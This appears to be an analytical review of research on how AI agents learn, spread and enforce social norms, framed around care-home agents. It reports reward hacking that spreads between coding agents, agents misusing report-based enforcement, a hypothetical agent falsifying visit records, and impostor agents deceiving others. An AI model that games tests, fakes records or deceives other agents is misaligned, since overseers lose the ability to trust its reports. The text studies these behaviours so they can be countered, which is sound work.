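Without guidance, the models kept out of private rooms only 0.7% of the time but reached their goals in 67.4% of trials, so they often succeeded by breaking the norm. When given the rule, they kept out of private rooms 71.3% of the time.

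Giving Gemini five general norms retrieved from a large collection raised its compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%, although nobody had checked whether those norms were relevant. Describing the important objects and their positions, without mentioning any norm, raised compliance to 67.1%. Gemini could usually work out what to do once the important objects had been identified. Before a care agent enters a room, its harness could therefore prompt it to identify who is there and what they are doing.

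The scenes were short and synthetic, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the norms in them are not universal. Even when given the specific rule, the models both completed the errand and followed the norm only about half the time. As the guidance became clearer, they overlooked the norm less often but more often sacrificed one aim for the other.

### Quiet sanctions and changing norms

Real communities are harder to learn from than NormGym, where the norm never changes and every violation immediately draws a public sanction. People often show disapproval by going silent or avoiding someone, and may do so days later. If staff visibly react to only a few of a care agent's violations, the agent may break a norm many times without seeing a reaction and conclude that the norm doesn't exist.

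Long experience can also make an agent slow to notice that a norm has ended. Suppose it has watched 50 people walk behind the armchairs, and then the home rearranges the lounge and everyone starts walking straight across. If the agent assumes that norms never change, and uses the same probabilities as before, it has to see 36 people cross the middle before it concludes that there is probably no norm. If it had seen only five people take the detour, three people crossing the middle would have been enough. A long-lived agent should therefore give old observations less weight, as it should with old evidence about what a resident likes.

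Norms can also disappear because newcomers get too few chances to learn them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated a group of six agents in which a novice replaced each agent that died. A prohibition survived even when each agent lived only 50 steps, because everyone followed it all the time. Obligations that applied to only one role, such as cleaning the river, tended to die out even when agents lived 600 steps, because a novice had only one other agent to learn them from. A home that often replaces its agents could lose its rarer duties in the same way unless someone writes them down.

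### Whether an agent should learn bad norms

Suppose the staff of a care home talk about residents with dementia as if they weren't in the room, and tease a colleague who includes them in the conversation. A care agent should learn this norm, because it needs to predict how staff will treat residents and may need to report it, but it should not follow the norm. Hadfield and her colleagues likewise distinguish normative competence from normative compliance, which is following the community's rules.

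Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents lack this separation, because they follow any norm they believe in strongly enough. When three of them started with no norms, they came to agree on several, many of them silly, and the researchers note that the same mechanism can stabilise harmful ones. In a care home, the laundry, medicines and care agents might each see the others avoid a corridor by chance and conclude that a rule forbids using it. All three would then avoid the corridor, and its residents would get everything late because of a rule that no person wanted.

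Training can also preserve norms that people have given up. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses robots whose designers use children's stories as examples of good behaviour. Even stories from ten or twenty years ago may reflect ideas about parenting that have since gone out of fashion, and robots trained on these stories could keep those ideas going.

Hadfield and her colleagues want agents to have an equivalent of Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined observer who is fair-minded and well informed. In Smith's account, a moral person tries not to deserve blame, even when nobody would blame her. An agent with such a spectator would speak to the residents with dementia whether or not the staff approved. However, Smith's spectator judges by the community's standards, so its judgment depends on who belongs to the community. An observer who had learned only from the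 staff might not object if the agent ignored these residents, while one who had also learned from residents and their families probably would. The home has to decide whose standards count, because the agent can't learn that from sanctions alone.

By default, an agent could follow harmless norms, refuse those that hurt someone, and ask before dropping one that seems pointless. It will sometimes misjudge which norms are harmful, so it should also show people a list of the norms it thinks it has learned. Staff and residents could then cross out any that don't exist and any real ones they don't want to keep.

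## Whether agents can hold one another to norms that serve people

Staff can correct the norms that one agent has learned, but the agents in a care home also learn from one another, often when nobody is watching. Suppose several agents share the night rounds, and each must check on its residents at two o'clock and record the visit. If one agent records visits it never made, the others may copy it or try to stop it. To stop it they need enforcement, which means making an agent worse off when it breaks the norm.

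### Norms that arise among agents

There is early evidence that language-model agents can develop norms. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) placed ten characters, run on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in a simulated café for two simulated days. Some liked to smoke indoors or talk loudly, and others objected. Three were "norm entrepreneurs", which began with their own standards and tried to win others over. In all five runs, the group adopted norms against indoor smoking and noise. One smoker put out his cigarette after a complaint, lit another 12 minutes later, and got a second complaint. The next day he reminded someone else of the rule.

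The characters were evenly split over tipping, but two of the three entrepreneurs favoured it, and tipping became the norm every time. Whether a norm spreads may therefore depend more on persistent campaigners than on its merits. Ren and colleagues warn that harmful norms could arise in the same way. However, they had instructed the characters to watch for behaviour that conflicted with their own standards, so the experiment does not show that agents would start campaigning unprompted.

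Agents can also converge on a convention without any of them campaigning for it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents from a group of 24 and gave both points when they chose the same letter. Each agent remembered only its last five rounds and did not know that it belonged to a group. The whole group still settled on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. The researchers then added agents that always chose a different letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these had to make up from 2% to 67% of the group to overturn the convention.

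Conformity can even hold a group to a view that its members would not otherwise choose. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents how many others supported each of two opinions, then asked them to pick one. One formula fitted nearly all of the results from nine models and 100 pairs of opinions:

P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

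P is the chance that an agent picks the first opinion. The group's balance, m, runs from −1, when everyone supports the second opinion, to 1, when everyone supports the first. β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning. The function tanh turns any number into a value between −1 and 1.

If β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the first opinion 60% of the time. If 90% of the group supports the second opinion, the agent picks the first only 6% of the time, so the group keeps the second opinion. In one experiment, 35 agents with a fixed opinion joined a group of 50 and changed its view, and the change lasted after they left. De Marzo and colleagues call such a group misaligned, meaning only that it holds the opposite of the view it would have reached from an even split.

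### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what agents do rather than which opinion they pick. Across 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents wrote code to solve programming problems. One test in each problem expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents from tailoring their code to the tests and told them to report any problem they could not solve as specified. Agents cheated by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

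When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. The share that cheated was 4% when the record contained only honest work and 94% when it contained a cheat that the check had accepted.

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still copied it when shown a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat's author. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

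Vaid offers two explanations. First, agents may treat acceptance as permission. Merely telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. Second, a cheat shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied it even after it was rejected. If so, deleting rejected cheats from the record might help, but Vaid did not test this.

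Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came early, before the record showed the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was shown as accepted. A second warning also helped. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. In networks of 256 agents that each saw six neighbours' work, a single cheat led 30% to cheat within three rounds, compared with 12% when there were warnings.

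Cheating also carried over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, it cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32%. This suggests that a long-lived agent may lose some bad habits if it keeps its notes but not its full log, which can also reduce drift caused by imitating its own past actions.

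Most of these figures come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But which models resist cheating may depend on the setting. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, that cheating passes between agents. Vaid notes that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study.

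Whether agents cheat also depends on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents in Vaid's networks cheated on a second problem. Outside the laboratory, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread between agents, though it is unclear how strongly.

Vaid's remedy is to accept work only after it passes hidden tests, so that honest agents have time to object. For the night rounds, the home could mark each visit as unconfirmed until a door sensor or a nurse confirms it.

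### Enforcement that agents cannot easily abuse

A warning does nothing if the offender ignores it. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another for breaking norms, and a report could lead to the offender's removal. They simulated agents that advertised products, competed as chatbots or fished in a shared lake. The norms came from real policies, such as advertising standards. Half the agents in each group behaved badly because of their training or instructions. Simple enforcement schemes were open to abuse by the agents they were meant to restrain, even when nobody had trained or told those agents to abuse them.

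Schemes that tracked how reliable each agent's reports had been did better. If an agent has made v true reports and f false ones, its reliability score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When agents report someone, the scheme adds up the reporting agents' scores, and once the total is high enough, a small language model checks the accusation. Reports from an agent with a poor record therefore add little to the total.

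In a stricter version, each false report counts more than the last. The first counts k times as much as a true report, the second 2k times, the third 3k times, and so on. Suppose k is 3 and an agent has made four true reports and four false ones. Its score is 6/11, or 0.55, under the simple formula, but 6/37, or 0.16, under the stricter one. An agent with nine true reports and one false report still scores 0.73 under the stricter formula. Ye and Steinhardt tried five schemes in 12 combinations of setting and bad behaviour. The stricter version ranked first or second in 11 of them at removing bad agents while sparing good ones.

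The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, and the stricter version would need a change to work for agents that serve for years. If an honest agent is wrong about one report in ten, its score falls from 0.73 after ten reports to 0.36 after 100 and 0.06 after 1,000, so the scheme would eventually ignore its most experienced honest reporter. Letting old mistakes expire would solve this.

In these simulations, people wrote the norms and the scheme carried out the removals. Agents that have to enforce norms without such help face the central problem in Hadfield and Weingast's theory, which is that punishing leaves the punisher worse off. Each agent would do better to leave the punishing to others, which Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, call second-order free-riding.

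Agents do not seem to solve this problem by themselves. *Internal vs. External* (2026) let agents discuss what rules to adopt, and in 30 runs they never proposed that members pay to punish one another. They left penalties to an overseer or the simulation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models tend to free-ride in public goods games, where members contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. But *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that Qwen 2.5 models' contributions stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, whereas people's usually decline.

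An easier way to punish offenders is to refuse to deal with them. Newer language models may be inclined to do this. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* reports that they often judge it good to refuse to cooperate with someone who has a bad reputation, while older and smaller models tend to judge any refusal to cooperate as bad.

### A farming game

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asks whether refusing to trade could keep a whole population of agents serving people after people had lost control of it. This is a harder test than the repeated dealings between two agents described earlier, because agents that behave badly do not learn from punishment and can only die out.

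Each agent runs a farm that grows either barley or hops, and a round has three stages:

1. Every farm plants a crop.
2. Each barley farm meets a hops farm. If both agree to trade, they brew beer and each gets a share. If either refuses, neither gets any.
3. Each farm decides how much of its beer to send to people and how much to invest in expansion.

Some farms then die, and others take over their land. The more a farm has invested, the more likely it is to gain land, and the new farm inherits its constitution, a short list of rules in plain language. Farms can read each other's constitutions before they trade.

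Beer that goes to people does nothing for a farm's growth, so farms that share leave fewer copies of themselves. The replicator equation gives the speed at which a type of farm spreads:

change in μ = μ × (f − f̄) / f̄

Here μ is the type's share of all farms, f is how much a farm of that type invests on average, and f̄ is the average investment across all farms. A type grows if it invests more than average.

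Suppose 90% of farms are altruists, which send half their beer to people and trade with anyone, and the other 10% are selfish and send people nothing. If each trade gives a farm one unit of beer, altruists have 0.5 left to invest and selfish farms have 1, so the average is 0.55. The altruists' share changes at a rate of 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.55)/0.55, or about −0.08. They lose 8 percentage points in roughly the time it takes for the number of deaths to equal the number of farms, and the loss speeds up at first as selfish farms multiply.

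### Why only a self-referring rule holds

Altruistic farms could protect themselves by refusing to trade with farms that don't share. A selfish newcomer would then have almost no one to trade with. But a farm that keeps sharing and drops the refusal rule would lose nothing, because the others check only whether it shares. It might gain, since it could also trade with selfish farms. Once enough farms have dropped the rule, selfish farms can spread.

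A second rule could require farms to refuse anyone who trades with non-sharers. But nobody checks whether farms follow that rule either, so they can ignore it without penalty, and then nothing enforces the first rule. Chassang proves that any finite stack of such rules fails in this way, starting with the top rule and working down.

Recursive enforcement avoids this with a rule that farms refuse to trade with anyone that doesn't share, doesn't enforce sharing, or lacks the rule itself. Any farm that weakens its constitution in any way loses its trading partners.

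If a fraction u of farms is selfish, a recursive enforcer finds a willing partner with probability 1 − u. It gives half its beer to people, so it invests 0.5 × (1 − u) on average. Selfish farms can trade only with one another and invest u. These amounts are equal when u is 1/3, so enforcers drive out selfish minorities smaller than that. If three of ten farms were selfish, each would invest 0.3 while each enforcer invested 0.35, and the selfish farms would tend to die out. If four were selfish, they would invest 0.4 each and the enforcers 0.3, and the selfish farms would tend to take over. If enforcers give people a fraction s of their beer, the threshold is (1 − s)/(2 − s), so the more they give, the smaller the selfish minority they can resist.

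A population of selfish farms is stable too, because a lone generous farm grows more slowly than its neighbours or finds nobody it is willing to trade with. Recursive rules can also protect bad norms. If farms kept all their beer and refused to deal with anyone whose constitution differed from theirs, then by the same arithmetic they could drive out minorities of up to one half. People therefore still have to make sure that the norms agents enforce are worth keeping.

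### What constant mutation does

This test of stability assumes that one small group of mutants appears and the population then has time to recover. In a long-lived population, new mutants keep appearing and sometimes spread by chance. Chassang therefore also calculates how much time a finite population spends in each state over the very long run, assuming mutations are rare and equally common in both directions.

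Take ten farms again, with half of all beer going to people. If all ten are recursive enforcers and one turns selfish, the chance that selfishness takes over the whole population is 1/1.5⁹, or about 2.6%. If all ten are selfish and one becomes an enforcer, the chance that enforcement takes over is 1/3⁹, or about one in 20,000. Selfishness is 512 times likelier to take over, so enforcers hold the population only 1/513 of the time, or about 0.2%. For N farms, their share is

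(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1))

The imbalance arises because enforcers in a minority refuse most of the trades open to them and still give away half of what they earn.

The long run in this result can take a very long time to arrive. Ten enforcer farms would withstand about 38 separate mutations on average before one took over. For 100 farms, the same formula gives more than 10¹⁷ mutations, so enforcement could easily outlast any care home. Enforcement in a large population is at risk mainly when enough farms mutate at about the same time to pass the one-third limit.

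### Pragmatic enforcement

In Chassang's solution, farms share and exclude others only when enough farms are doing the same. These pragmatic enforcers behave like selfish farms while they are few. Once they reach a first threshold, which must be at least half the population, they trade only with one another. Once they reach a second, they begin to share, and they share more as their numbers grow, up to a maximum fraction s. The second threshold must be no lower than the first and at least 1/(2 − s), so if s is one half, sharing cannot begin until two thirds of farms are pragmatic.

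In the table, ten farms begin to exclude others when five are pragmatic, begin to share when more than seven are, and share half when nine or more are.

| Pragmatic farms | Whom they trade with | Share sent to people | Each pragmatic farm invests | Each selfish farm invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Anyone | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | One another | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | One another | 0% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
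| 7 | One another | 0% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 8 | One another | 25% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | One another | 50% | 0.45 | 0.1 |

A pragmatic farm never invests less than a selfish one, so selfishness never has an advantage. Chassang proves that under these conditions, every farm is pragmatic at least half of the time in the long run. In this example the share is about 98%, compared with 0.2% for recursive enforcers.

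Lee and colleagues found a similar advantage in a different model, where players on a grid paid to fine neighbours who contributed nothing. Some players doubled both their fines and what they paid to impose them, but only in groups where at least half the members contributed. This drove out free-riders with basic fines about 15% lower than those needed under uniform punishment. Doubling fines where free-riders were in the majority mostly wasted the punishers' resources.

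The drawback is that people get nothing until pragmatic farms are a large majority. That may be tolerable for a norm about how much to give, since a generous farm that dies out gives nothing either, but it would be unacceptable for many other norms. For example, a care agent that kept residents' medical records private only while most other agents did so would stop protecting residents' privacy when they most needed it.

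### How the constitutions fared in simulation

Chassang tested the theory on farms run by a language model, GPT-6 Luna. There were four constitutions, with ten runs for each. Each run lasted 100 rounds and started with 100 farms that had the same constitution. Altruists had a rule to send at least half their beer to people. Altruistic enforcers also refused partners that did not commit to sending at least 40%. Recursive enforcers had the self-referring rule as well. Pragmatic enforcers relaxed their trading rules when people had received less than 40% of the beer in the previous round, and sent 30% instead of half if their partner did not share.

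| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Total beer | Trades that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Recursive enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The theory predicted the order correctly. Recursive enforcers sent people a larger share than altruistic enforcers did, but hardly any more beer, because they refused so many trades. Pragmatic enforcers refused about as many, but people received 25% more beer. The order was the same in ten runs with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. In a single run with GPT-5 mini under one version of the rules, recursive enforcers ranked behind altruistic ones.

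Sharing declined over time under all four constitutions. By the last 20 rounds, people were getting only about 6% of the beer under the first three. Pragmatic enforcers shared more throughout, but their sharing also declined. Farms usually became selfish gradually, as their commitments to people weakened, became more conditional, or were replaced by advice about growth and seeds. Many farms were still refusing trades at the end, even though much of the sharing that these refusals were meant to protect had stopped.

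The set-up partly explains the decline. In each round, the simulation had a one-in-four chance of replacing one of a farm's ten possible rules, chosen at random, with a new one based only on that round's events. A given rule therefore had a 2.5% chance of being replaced each round, and would survive 100 rounds only about 8% of the time, even without competition from selfish farms. Every farm also revised its whole constitution after each round, and the constitution was the only place it could store facts about seeds.

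Chassang chose such rapid change to keep the simulations affordable. A care home could avoid much of this loss by keeping its basic rules where agents can't edit them, as Chen did to protect rules from bad summaries. That would not help against outside agents whose owners had changed their rules.

### When refusing to trade would fail

Farms in the model can see one another's true rules, but suppose a selfish farm could sometimes pass as an enforcer. Among many enforcers that give people half their beer, each enforcer invests about 0.5, while the impostor invests 1 whenever its disguise works. The impostor spreads if it deceives more than half its partners. If enforcers gave people only 10%, it would have to deceive more than 90% of them. The more enforcers give people, the fewer partners an impostor has to deceive in order to spread.

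Ely and Szentes (2024) also find transparency crucial in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, which models firms that use AI to produce goods and more AI. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), without perfect transparency, the only stable outcome of competition cuts people's consumption to catastrophic levels.

Publishing an agent's constitution would not be enough, because a model can judge an act harmful and do it anyway, as the tests of Claude Mythos 5 showed. Chassang suggests that agents could instead judge one another by what they have done. Ye and Steinhardt's reliability scores are one way to record those actions, though they depend on someone checking the reports. For example, the care agent could stop relying on a medicines agent whose deliveries repeatedly failed to match its records.

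Refusing to trade also does not work against an agent that needs no trading partners. If one company grew both barley and hops, it could brew alone and ignore the enforcers. Chassang accepts that the approach cannot work if production becomes heavily concentrated, but argues that a few companies could supply most language models without controlling the agents that use them. That seems right about trade, but agents built on the same model may share weaknesses, so one persuasive cheat could win over many of them at once.

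In the farming game, behaviour spreads mainly when a successful farm takes over a dead one's land, which gives exclusion time to work. Vaid's agents, by contrast, copied a cheat as soon as they saw it. Chassang recognises that ideas can spread this way but leaves that out of the model for simplicity. The paper's discussion does propose training agents to recognise bad behaviour in others, keep the evidence and report it to people. Such reports could stop a cheat before it spread, whereas refusing to trade would be too slow.

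The assumption that serving people always slows an agent's growth is perhaps the most pessimistic one, since customers usually pay for good service and developers make more copies of the agents that customers choose. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich make a related objection to the claim that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, so it need not favour these drives in AI as it did in animals.

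Even modest payment would change the farming game. If people return supplies worth half the beer they receive, a farm that shares half its beer has 0.75 left to invest after each trade. Recursive enforcers can then drive out selfish minorities of up to 3/7, and in the long run, ten farms spend 7% of their time as enforcers instead of 0.2%. If people return the full value, the figure is 50%. But payment rewards whatever the payer can see. A family that renews a contract because the records show all of its mother's night visits is also paying for visits that were recorded but never made.
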